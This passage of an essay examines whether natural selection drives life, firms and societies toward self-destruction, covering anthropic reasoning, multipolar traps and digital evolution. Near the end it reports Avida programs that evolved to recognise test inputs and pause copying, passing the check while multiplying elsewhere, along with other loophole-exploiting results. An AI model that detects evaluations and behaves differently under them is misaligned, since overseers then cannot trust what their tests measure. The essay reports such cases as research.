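*ExoGaia* is a computer model built to test whether such bottlenecks can occur. In *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (2018), microbes change the composition of a planet's atmosphere and therefore its temperature, which keeps some planets habitable. Alcabes and Olson (2019), in *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations*, then subjected the planets to sudden cooling, sudden warming and gradual warming. Life was most likely to survive on the planets where it had also regulated the climate without these disturbances. The outcome therefore depended partly on the planet where life started.

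*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) links the bottleneck to the idea of resets with memory. A young biosphere needs luck to establish regulation, but an old one is likely to have established it already, because diversity has accumulated through earlier crises. Arthur and Nicholson infer that most planets should have either abundant life or none.

A stronger idea related to the bottleneck, the inhabitance paradox, is that a planet stays habitable only if it is inhabited. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues' model suggests otherwise, and astronomers may eventually be able to test the idea with telescopes. If old planets with liquid water nearly always show signs of life, life probably helps to keep them habitable. If many such planets are lifeless, geology alone can keep a planet habitable. Neither result would show how many biospheres had destroyed themselves, unless astronomers could also work out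 why the dead planets died.

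## What survivors can infer about how fragile life is

Every catastrophe in the fossil record left survivors, because one that killed everything would have left nobody to study it. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect. Kristian Ronn, an entrepreneur formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based his Fragility of Life Hypothesis on it in his 2024 book, *The Darwinian Trap*, and an online summary of the book. According to the hypothesis, natural selection tends to make life destroy itself, and life on Earth may have lasted this long by luck.

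### From selection to fragility

Ronn argues that selection rewards short-term gains, even ruinous ones, and that some of those gains may be fatal to all life. Since nobody could find a fatal one in their own past, Ronn concludes that life's long record on Earth doesn't show that life is robust.

The experiments with cheating bacteria support the claim about short-term gains, at least as a possibility. For the fatal gains, Ronn borrows an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared new technologies to balls drawn from an urn. In Ronn's version, the balls are evolutionary innovations. White ones are beneficial, such as bodies with many cells. Grey ones, such as viruses and predators, do harm that life can survive. A black ball is a "kamikaze mutation" that ends all life. Ronn imagines a lethal virus wiping out early life when life existed only around hot ocean vents. He suspects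 that competition favours increasingly harmful grey balls.

The existence of black balls is a conjecture, because nobody has seen one. Ronn cites *Myxococcus xanthus* and the bacteria that acidify their surroundings, but accepts that these cases don't qualify, because each harms only one species. He also says he doesn't know how likely his hypothesis is to be true.

### Ten billion rooms

To show how survivors could be misled, Ronn imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem and inhabitants who don't know the other rooms exist. In every generation, a sixth of the population is born with a gene for aggressive consumption, which may help its carriers at first but eventually exhausts the room's resources. After 126 generations, only one room still contains life. Its inhabitants see a long, stable history and think life is safe.

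This result follows if each room has a one-in-six chance of dying in each generation. The expected number of rooms still alive is then

10<sup>10</sup> × (5/6)<sup>126</sup> ≈ 1.05

A gene carried by a sixth of the population is a different assumption. If each room holds 100 individuals and one carrier is enough to destroy it, the chance that a room has no carriers in a given generation is (5/6)<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 83 million. About 120 rooms would survive the first generation, and almost certainly none would survive the second. If carriers have to spread before they do serious harm, a room's fate depends on how strongly selection favours them and whether anything suppresses them, and the thought experiment leaves both out.

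The survivors would also know about the gene, since a sixth of them would carry it. They could be unaware of the danger only if it destroyed a room soon after appearing. The thought experiment works better with a rare mutation that does this and has a one-in-six chance of arising in each room in each generation.

### What the inhabitants can learn from being alive

Suppose an inhabitant of generation 126 considers two hypotheses. Either the rooms are fragile, with a one-in-six risk per generation, or they are robust, and every room lasts a million generations. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Anyone who asks which is true must be in a room that survived, whichever hypothesis holds, so survival seems to be no evidence for either one.

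That reasoning takes the inhabitant's existence for granted. The outcome depends on what exactly counts as the evidence:

| Evidence in generation 126 | Probability if rooms are fragile | Probability if rooms are robust |
|---|---|---|
| At least one room is alive | 65% | 100% |
| This particular room is alive | 1 in 9.5 billion | 100% |

Knowing that at least one room survived barely helps us choose between the hypotheses, but knowing that a particular room survived is nearly conclusive evidence for the one that makes survival more likely. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts someone should reason from if they could not have found themselves in a dead room.

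Under the self-indication assumption, an observer's existence supports hypotheses that make it more likely. Robust rooms would hold about 9.5 billion times as many people in generation 126, so the assumption favours them by that factor. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe an awkward consequence of the assumption, the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. If one theory of the universe implies a trillion times as many observers as another, a philosopher who relies on the assumption will be almost certain of the first theory before anyone does an experiment.

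The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which observers reason as if each were a random member of some group of observers. The result depends on which group they use. If the group is everyone who ever lives, the chance of being in generation 126 is about one in 50 billion with fragile rooms and one in a million with robust rooms, so being in that generation favours robust rooms by about 50,000 to one. If the group is only the people in generation 126, all of them live in surviving rooms under either hypothesis, so they can infer almost nothing from survival.

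Ronn needs something like the narrower group to conclude that the inhabitants learn nothing about how common the gene is. That choice looks arbitrary for the rooms, but it is more natural for the Earth, where nobody existed to ask the question for billions of years.

So far, every room has faced the same risk. Suppose instead that one room in a million is safe and the rest are fragile. After 126 generations, 10,000 safe rooms and about one fragile room would survive. An inhabitant could be confident of living in a safe room, but would be wrong to think that most rooms were safe to begin with. Trammell makes the same point about planets in a comment on Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The longer life survives on Earth, the stronger the evidence that Earth is friendly to life, but this does not show that other planets are.

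### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that observers systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have prevented those observers from existing. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that have no observers to look back on them.

In one example, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of the periods that humanity survives, only one in 11 contains a catastrophe. Survivors who estimated the risk from this frequency would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5.

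Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that calculation but argues that it answers the wrong question. Survivors know the frequency and want to know the chance. Suppose they look back on 11 periods with one eruption, and compare a chance of one half with a chance of one in 11:

| | Chance of 1/2 | Chance of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
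| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Given survival, a single eruption is about four times as probable under the higher chance as under the lower one, but survival itself is about 280 times as probable under the lower chance. Together, these favour the lower chance by 72 to one. Thomas thinks those who find a large bias have left out the evidence from survival.

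Survivors can therefore learn about fatal disasters from non-fatal ones, as long as both have the same cause. Life has survived the Great Oxidation and several snowball glaciations, which would be surprising if such events usually killed everything. But a mutation that always kills everything would leave no near misses to count. The record of near misses may also be biased, because humans may owe their existence to some past disasters as well as to the absence of others. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that only an asteroid within a narrow range of sizes could have caused the mass extinction that led to humans at this time.

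Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She would take Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare there. He argues that an Earthling who knows the same facts should agree with her, even though the Earthling could not have observed the alternative.

However, what Jill can infer depends on how she came to study the Earth. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. The researcher learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. If Jill had searched billions of planets for one with life, she would be like the researcher who sought out centenarians.

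In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), Toby Crisford asks what people should do if they believe in the shadow. Suppose a player of Russian roulette picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player survives the first shot and has to take another with either gun. Players who always keep the same gun survive both shots about half the time, while players who always switch survive about once in 1,000. The choice of gun would make no difference if surviving the first shot were uninformative.

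Crisford finds that the shadow appears only if there are many inhabited planets and observers compare themselves only with those at the same point in their planet's history. If they compare themselves with a broader group, the shadow mostly disappears. In the thread started by Rose, Lukas Finnveden gives a two-planet example in which the risk of extinction is either 50% or 10%, and both are equally likely at first. After one planet survives, the probability that the risk is 50% falls to 36% under the self-indication assumption and to 38.5% under self-sampling, whereas a full shadow would leave it at 50%.

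Alexey Turchin defends the anthropic shadow. He accepts that the self-indication assumption favours universes where planets are safer, but replies that a danger common to all Earth-like planets would remain, because there would be no safer ones to favour. In his illustration, if a sterilising catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening every 100 million years, the Earth would have had about one chance in 35 trillion of going 4.5 billion years without one. His main worry is that such a catastrophe may be overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. Life's survival is compatible with this possibility but is not evidence for it, and Turchin has to assume that the danger is common to all Earth-like planets. His argument is stronger for unprecedented actions, since a planet's past cannot show that it is safe from something it has never undergone.

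Survivors can also use facts that their survival does not guarantee. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, considered events that would sterilise a whole region of space and prevent new planets from forming there. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred with 95% confidence that such events occur less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. The method doesn't work for self-destruction, because life starts afresh on each new planet, however late the planet forms.

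### The silent sky

Ronn also appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations even though the universe seems to offer so many places for life. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how far self-copying machines could have spread by now. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have reached half the universe if civilisations had launched them at a rate of only about one per million galaxies. The lack of any sign of such machines suggests that civilisations that expand this way are extremely rare.

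One proposed explanation is the Great Filter, a step between lifeless matter and a spacefaring civilisation that almost nothing gets past. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) gives the origin of life and the first many-celled organisms as examples of filters that humanity has already passed, and technological self-destruction as one that may lie ahead. Ronn suggests that natural selection destroys life all along the way, rather than at a single filter.

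A rare origin of life would explain the silence as well as self-destruction does. Turchin cites an estimate by Totani that random chemistry would produce self-copying RNA on only one planet in 10<sup>100</sup>. If that is even roughly right, the sky would be silent even if life never destroyed itself. Ronn replies that life may be an almost inevitable product of the right chemistry. Life's early start on Earth seems to support him, but Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could still be rare. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers can only arise on planets where life began early, however rare those planets are.

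Ronn also cites work by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who estimated that the major evolutionary transitions are so improbable that we may be alone in the observable universe. But that estimate doesn't show that biospheres tend to die. A planet where microbes live for ten billion years without evolving into anything else would send no more signals than a dead one. Kipping adds that critics have forcefully challenged the "hard steps" model, in which intelligence requires several very improbable transitions.

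The apparent absence of other civilisations may not need a special explanation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites an argument by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that the biology is too uncertain for an empty universe to be surprising. Alternatively, civilisations may exist but stay at home, limit their growth or avoid inhabited systems. Kipping notes, however, that explanations requiring all civilisations to behave alike have drawn strong criticism.

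All these explanations predict silence, so observing silence doesn't show that self-destruction is the cause. Finding life elsewhere with a separate origin would weaken the case that life rarely begins, but slow evolution and quiet civilisations would remain alternatives to Ronn's hypothesis.

Ronn's remaining evidence is that life now seems close to destruction, with threats such as climate change, man-made pandemics and nuclear war. He cites a 2022 study that projected a large nuclear war could kill 5 billion people. Microbes in the sea floor would survive such a war, so the projection is poor evidence that life as a whole is fragile.

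### Why diverse life is hard to kill

When a reader asked for the best arguments against his hypothesis, Ronn answered that if life is diverse enough, a kamikaze mutation can hardly kill all of it, and the rest can recover. He mentioned equations for competing species which suggest that populations stabilize after a catastrophe. Those equations are weak support because they can also produce endless cycles and usually treat the environment as fixed.

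Life's diversity is a better reason to think it is hard to wipe out. If life occupies 100 separate habitats and a disaster has a 90% chance of wiping out each one independently, the chance that it wipes out all of them is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. To end all life, a mutation that spreads by outcompeting its neighbours would have to reach every habitat, including ones where its carriers cannot live. The only way around this is to change something that all habitats share, such as the planet's temperature, and it would have to do so before its carriers died and the change stopped.

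This objection is strong because it relies on how organisms live and spread, not on the fact that life has survived so far, so the selection effect doesn't weaken it. It also makes the constant risk in the rooms a poor model of a biosphere, because the risk should fall as life spreads and diversifies. Ronn's hypothesis is most plausible for very young life, such as a few kinds of microbe around a single group of vents, which one virus might have wiped out.

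Ronn's argument removes one reason for confidence that life in general is robust. If there have been many biospheres, some would probably have lasted as long as ours even if most destroyed themselves, so Earth's history is only weak evidence of robustness. People who accept the self-indication assumption reject even this conclusion. But the argument gives no reason to expect doom, because the dead rooms are imaginary and nobody knows whether life has died out on any real planets. Ronn thinks the most reliable ways to find out are detailed simulations of evolution and a continued search for life elsewhere in the solar system.

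## Selection among firms, states and cultures

Ronn thinks natural selection acts on companies, countries and ideas as well as on organisms, and that it can push them all toward ruin. Selection literally acts on companies, countries and ideas only if they vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, as Lewontin's conditions require.

### What counts as a copy

Firms differ in their products and routines, and they keep many of their routines when the staff change. A firm rarely has anything like offspring, but it may grow or outlast its rivals, or its rivals may imitate it. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* describes three similar processes among cultural groups: some groups grow faster than others, some have customs that their neighbours copy, and some defeat others in direct conflict. Copying can spread a custom without any group dying out.

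Lobster fishers in Maine, for example, form "gangs" that defend territories. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* points out that a gang can see the radio antennas on its neighbours' boats, so radios can spread by imitation. Gangs can't see each other's bookkeeping, so a good bookkeeping system might spread only because gangs without one tend to fail.

Selection probably works much faster on firms than on states. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, compare about 200 nations, which last around 250 years each, with some 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. They expect selection to favour nations that look after the resources in their own territory, but to favour companies that acquire resources regardless of the harm to others. As evidence, they show that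 companies with higher revenue emit more carbon. This evidence is weak, because large companies would emit more even if emissions didn't help them grow.

People can also drop a practice before anyone has failed, because they foresee its effects. This is deliberate choice rather than selection, but competition limits which choices last. For example, a firm that pays for cleaner production may lose its customers to a cheaper rival. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* suggests treating cultural evolution as a set of shifting constraints within which people try to make changes.

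### When nobody can afford to stop alone

Ronn uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward short-sighted behaviour that does widespread harm. These pressures often create a multipolar trap, in which any competitor that stops the behaviour alone loses out to the others.

Overfishing is one of his examples. Suppose that ten companies fish the same stock, and that each earns 10 million a year if they all keep to their quotas. A company that overfishes earns 4 million more from its larger catch, but it also reduces the earnings of all ten, including its own, by 1 million. One company's earnings, in millions, then depend on what the others do:

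| | Other nine keep to quota | Other nine overfish |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps to quota | 10 | 1 |
| Company overfishes | 13 | 4 |

Overfishing pays 3 million more in either column. If every company follows its own interest, all ten overfish and earn 4 million instead of 10.

So far this example involves only choice. Selection also operates if companies can fail. If each company needs 3 million a year to stay in business, a company that keeps to its quota on principle while the rest overfish will close. Only companies that overfish remain, even if most owners would have preferred restraint.

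Changing the rules can remove the trap. With a fine of 4 million for overfishing, the bottom row becomes 9 and 0, so keeping to the quota pays better whatever the others do. Ronn accepts that self-interest in free markets has lifted billions of people out of poverty. Competition is ruinous only where a competitor can gain by doing something that mostly harms others.

The table also doesn't show whether the fish survive, which depends on how large a catch the stock can bear. Ronn cites the cod of the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, which collapsed around 1990. Canada had set quotas there, but its scientists had overestimated the stock, and that error was partly responsible for the collapse.

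Ronn sees the same trap in arms races, including the race to build advanced AI. A country that disarms alone may be at the mercy of one that doesn't, so weapons have progressed from stone axes to nuclear bombs. He mentions the scientists at Los Alamos, who believed they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb. Allied investigators established in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project went on. People may therefore act as if trapped even when the rival they fear has dropped out, and competition alone doesn't explain such behavior.

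### Fourteen traps for humanity

In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) looked for evolutionary traps that affect the whole world. In biology, an evolutionary trap occurs when an animal prefers something that harms it, as when seabirds eat floating plastic because they can't tell it from food. For humanity, the researchers measured harm by well-being instead of survival and number of children.

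Researchers compiled the paper's list of traps at the Stockholm Resilience Centre from 2020 to 2022. In a questionnaire, 28 employees named 61 processes that shape the modern world. After four seminars on evolution, ten co-authors proposed traps, which were narrowed to 14 in two half-day workshops. Each trap had to begin as something useful, harm well-being worldwide (or be expected to), and have a mechanism that makes it hard to escape.

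Five of the traps, including climate change, pandemics and international conflict, come from growth and global connection. Another five, including nuclear weapons, chemical pollution and machines that act on their own, come from technology. The last four, including overconsumption and short-term thinking, arise because people don't see damage that happens far away or later.

The researchers propose that traps develop in four phases. People adopt an innovation, it spreads around the world, its harms stay hidden, and finally something makes the innovation very hard to reverse. In farming, for example, reliance on a few productive crops such as wheat and rice greatly increased the supply of calories but left it vulnerable to extreme weather and disease, according to GEDB's *Evolutionary traps for humanity* (2024), a summary from a Swedish research programme. Reversal is hard because institutions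 have grown up around intensive production. In other traps, the obstacle may be a climate tipping point, a conflict of interests, or the fact that people rarely forget how to make a technology they have invented.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues judged that 12 of the 14 traps could have reached the last phase, though four of those might still be in the third. Ten were growing. Three of the authors also assessed how each trap affects each of the others, which makes 14 × 13 = 182 possible effects. They judged that 83 make the other trap worse and six make it milder. International conflict, for instance, makes it harder to agree on cutting emissions. (They give the total of these effects as 87, although 83 and six make 89.)

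Expert judgement of this kind can produce a reasonable list of dangers, but it can't establish how often successful innovations turn into traps. The list included only traps with a mechanism that prevents escape, and nobody counted the innovations that have no such mechanism. The people who proposed the traps also rated them, so there was no independent check. Some of the indicators measure how far something has spread, not the harm it does. For example, the evidence that the AI trap is growing is rising investment and new kinds of AI and robots.

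It is also unclear how much selection contributes to several of the traps. People may overconsume because they don't see the damage, whether or not consuming more gives them an advantage over others. The researchers call the assessment a first step, and the lead author, Peter Søgaard Jørgensen, told GEDB that humanity can still break out of the traps.

### Losing what people value without extinction

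In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines two futures in which evolution keeps producing more complex and capable beings, but everything people care about disappears. He worried that this could happen without any fall in population.

In the first future, people can copy their minds into computers. These "uploads" find it cheaper to hire specialised software for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to think for themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nothing is conscious. In the second future, the workers are still conscious, but friendship, art and play have vanished because endless drudgery is more productive.

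Bostrom thinks an unusual period in history protects people today. They have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up, so for a long time the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Their population might double within days and keep growing until average income fell to the minimum needed to keep going. An upload that spent anything on pleasure would then be at a disadvantage.

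Bostrom doubts we can rely on play and art to survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could check their abilities directly. He adds that not every such display is worth having, and gives the example of ceremonies in the American Northwest at which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of wealth.

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic" for beings that stay conscious and keep such interests. They could fall far behind their rivals without dying out. Suppose they start with 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 1% a year while their rivals' grows by 2%. After about 470 years, they own half of all wealth. After 1,000 years, they own only 0.5%, though they are 21,000 times as rich as when they started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because their rivals would have taken most of the resources that could have supported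 worthwhile lives.

Preventing such rivals from arising would not be enough, since some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure. Bostrom therefore proposes changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic beings. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so selection would reappear among countries. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government, a stable alliance or a self-enforcing shared moral code.

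The argument is conditional on competition favouring such beings, which Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve. Nobody knows whether unconscious systems would do all useful work more efficiently. His remedy, a singleton, also carries a risk, since Bostrom (2006) accepts in *What is a singleton?* that one could be good, bad or neutral.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three things that might stop competition from taking the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among many countries, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include the first two, so only the third is new. A country that nobody could conquer could survive while being less productive than its neighbours, though they might still claim most of whatever nobody yet owned,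 such as resources in space.

### Too much competition or too little

The economist Robin Hanson is less troubled by a highly competitive future. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he also predicts that uploads would work hard for wages close to subsistence, but he expects most of them to find their lives worth living.

More recently, Hanson has worried that human cultures compete too little. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on a winding road only if the driver corrects its course quickly enough. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful customs, and their neighbours replaced them. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and, in his view, a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, while their surroundings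 and norms change faster than ever. He concludes that norms are drifting in harmful directions.

Hanson exempts technology and business methods, because a single firm can try something new and others can copy it. He is concerned with norms that people can hardly change on their own, and his main example is low fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, until small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, replace today's dominant culture. A group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would reach 8 billion in less than 300 years. But few groups grow that fast for so long, and some of the children leave the group.

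The decline in fertility is well documented, but its cause is disputed. Hanson also offers little evidence that other trends he dislikes, such as growing regulation, result from weaker selection. Low fertility is harmful by definition if success means leaving descendants, but people may reasonably want other things. Hanson replies that a culture must last to achieve anything in the long run. In the forum discussion *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a participant defending him adds that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall.

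Bostrom and Hanson agree that people today don't behave in ways that maximise their number of descendants. Bostrom fears what will happen once selection changes that, and Hanson what will happen before it does. Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, would end the competition between cultures that Hanson wants to restore.

### Commons that lasted

In the early 1980s, many social scientists assumed that people who shared a pasture or fishery would ruin it unless outsiders intervened. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged this assumption in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which described communities that had managed shared resources on their own for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to graze only as many cows on the common pasture in summer as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check whether someone followed the rule, and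 nobody could gain by buying extra cows for the summer.

*Indigenous Sundanese Leadership* lists eight design principles that Ostrom drew from the successful cases. The group has clear boundaries, its rules suit local conditions, and the people affected can help change them. Outside authorities respect the group's right to make rules. Members monitor one another, punish violations mildly at first and more severely if they continue, and have a cheap way to settle disputes. Larger resources need several layers of organisation. In the fishing example, monitoring and punishment would serve the same purpose as the fine.

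A 2025 review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, supports the principles and suggests why they work. Clear boundaries, for instance, help members identify with the group. Ostrom looked for long-lived commons, so her cases don't show how often communities succeed. But she also examined failures, where most of the principles were missing. Her work disproves the claim that shared resources must end in tragedy. *Past management affects success of current joint forestry management institutions in Tajikistan* notes that she intended the principles for resources that a community can manage, so her work is less relevant to the atmosphere or the oceans.

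### Selection for cooperation

Competition between groups can favour restraint within them, but only if the groups differ, as Price's equation shows. Migration tends to erase genetic differences between groups, but newcomers often adopt local customs, so cultural differences can persist. The theory of cultural group selection holds that groups with cooperative customs have repeatedly displaced or influenced others.

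Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, considers it beyond doubt that larger and better organised groups have displaced others, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers. He is less convinced by the usual account of how groups come to cooperate, in which people conform to the majority. In experiments, people tend to copy whoever earns the most, which can reduce cooperation because selfish players often earn more. People also shape institutions to suit themselves, which often benefits the group too, since most people do better when their group does well. In such cases, deliberate choice explains much of what the theory attributes to selection.

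Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested a prediction of cultural group selection theory on 759 people from four herding peoples in Kenya. Participants were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose culture resembled their own. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not observe one group's customs replacing another's. According to *Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions*, researchers who attribute a rule to cultural group selection need to show that groups differed in the rule, that it affected how well the groups did, and that it could spread between them.

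Even where this kind of selection works, it favours cooperation within the group, and the group may use that cooperation against outsiders. Waring and colleagues suggest that fierce rivalry between the lobster gangs made their members more cooperative. They fear that rivalry between states over scarce resources could likewise favour more aggressive states and more destructive weapons.

### Arms races that ended

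States have sometimes agreed to halt arms races. In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which halted a race to build battleships. Competition partly shifted to smaller warships, and Japan withdrew from the treaty in the 1930s. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and each let the other's inspectors verify the destruction. That treaty lasted until 2019. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though much of that decline resulted from the end of the Cold War.

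These agreements worked because neither side had to stop alone, and inspections made cheating harder to hide. They also required foresight, which genes and bacteria don't have. But most were temporary, and the remaining warheads could still kill an enormous number of people. The 1987 Montreal Protocol has been more durable. It led countries to phase out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which was easier because industry could develop substitutes.

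### Why one world society has less protection

Selection among separate societies once provided a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's foresight. Suppose 1,000 societies each have a 5% chance of collapsing in any century. About 50 collapse in the first century, and the survivors can settle their land or learn from their mistakes. A single world society with the same risk has about a 40% chance of collapsing within 1,000 years, and it has no neighbours to replace it.

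Connected societies are also more likely to fail together. A harmful practice can spread everywhere before its effects become clear, and pollution or war in one region can damage all the others. Useful inventions and warnings spread faster too, but somebody has to recognise the danger and act on it.

Waring and colleagues argue that selection could produce customs for looking after a whole planet only if many societies competed, each with its own planet. "The problem is we have only one patch," they write. Nations and companies compete on this planet, and their competition often rewards those that use up shared resources. Waring and colleagues don't expect this to cause extinction soon, and they cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that global rules can arise without selection among worlds. But people have to design such rules and defend them against competitors who would gain by breaking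 them.

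## How evolution in software differs from evolution in organisms

Computer programs can vary, pass on their variations and differ in how many copies they leave, so they can meet Lewontin's conditions without any chemistry. Substrate independence is the claim that selection works the same way whatever the evolving things are made of. This is true of the conditions, which don't require any particular material, but not of the course selection takes, which also depends on how accurate the copies are, where new variants come from and what the population relies on.

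Heredity, variation and ecology differ even among organisms, which is why non-producers destroyed the bacterial population in the chemostat but not the yeast population. Software can differ from both bacteria and yeast far more than they differ from each other, so results from organisms apply to programs only where these three conditions are similar.

Software can also undergo selection without being alive. The theorist Robert Rosen argued that a program can never be alive, because an organism produces the causes of its own parts and a program depends on causes outside it. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reviews this dispute and assumes that virtual life is possible, but finds that no virtual system yet maintains itself, acts on its own goals and keeps adapting in the way fully living things do. A program can evolve without doing all of this, as Spiegelman's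 RNA did.

### How Darwinian a process is

In 2009, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely a process resembles the clearest cases of natural selection. In those cases, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, variation is plentiful, and copying is accurate but not perfect. Small changes tend to have small effects, so a population can improve step by step. Individuals succeed because of their own features more than by luck.

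Boudry and Friederich add that in the clearest cases traits pass only from parents to offspring, and nobody plans the changes. Three examples show how widely processes can differ on these scales:

| | Bacteria in a chemostat | Computer viruses | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | Rare | Almost none | Almost none |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation | Usually a programmer | Mostly planned changes |
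| Where traits come from | Nearly always one parent | One parent | Many earlier models |
| What success depends on | Growth in the vessel | Spread between machines | Choices by developers and customers |

Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution, because the viruses multiply without mutating. AI models are also far from the clearest cases, because engineers have some idea of what a change will do, borrow from rival designs and sometimes replace a whole design at once.

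A process low on these scales isn't necessarily safe. The *Paenibacillus* cultures poisoned themselves without evolving at all.

### Tierra and Avida

In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer he called Tierra. Random changes to the memory produced mutants, which competed for processor time and space. Whenever the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted old or faulty programs.

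Shorter programs take less time to copy, so many programs shrank, as Spiegelman's RNA had. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Programs with more than 23,000 instructions also appeared, and some of the larger types soon went extinct.

Some of the short programs had lost their copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites could not multiply without hosts, so they reproduced less when hosts became scarce. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by programs that took processor time from the parasites. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded those groups, but none of these changes left the memory empty.

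Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for performing calculations, so the shortest program is not always the fittest. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* describes experiments on a grid of 3,600 programs. When a better type arose, it gradually replaced the previous one. Types often died out in this way, but the grid remained full.

Selection in software can also fail to produce what researchers want. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) and observed that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often easier than achieving the result it is meant to represent. When researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, for example, tall ones evolved that gained speed by falling over.

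In another case, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to remove mutations that made programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Programs evolved that stopped copying when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed it and then multiplied quickly in the main population. The population did well, but the test no longer measured how fast programs copied outside it.

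### Replicators that arise from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, and Avida also starts with a ready-made replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala et al., 2024) instead started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, in a language where only ten of 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and split the result in two. Because the instructions could overwrite the strings, some programs came to copy themselves over their partners. In 40% of runs, such programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

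The researchers thought that replicators arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. Several members of the same Google team have since questioned this. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects a replicator even if it dies out before spreading. In the interacting population, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Among programs generated at random, with instructions making up about half of the bytes, the first appeared after about 450,000. Random generation can therefore produce a replicator without interaction, but a replicator needs interaction to spread.

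Once replicators exist, their spread can destroy other useful code. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave each program a mathematical formula to calculate. A correct answer raised the program's chance of interacting with another program from 30% to as much as 100%, but did not copy it. The first successful replicators needed all 32 bytes of a program for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the calculations, and the number of solved tasks fell.

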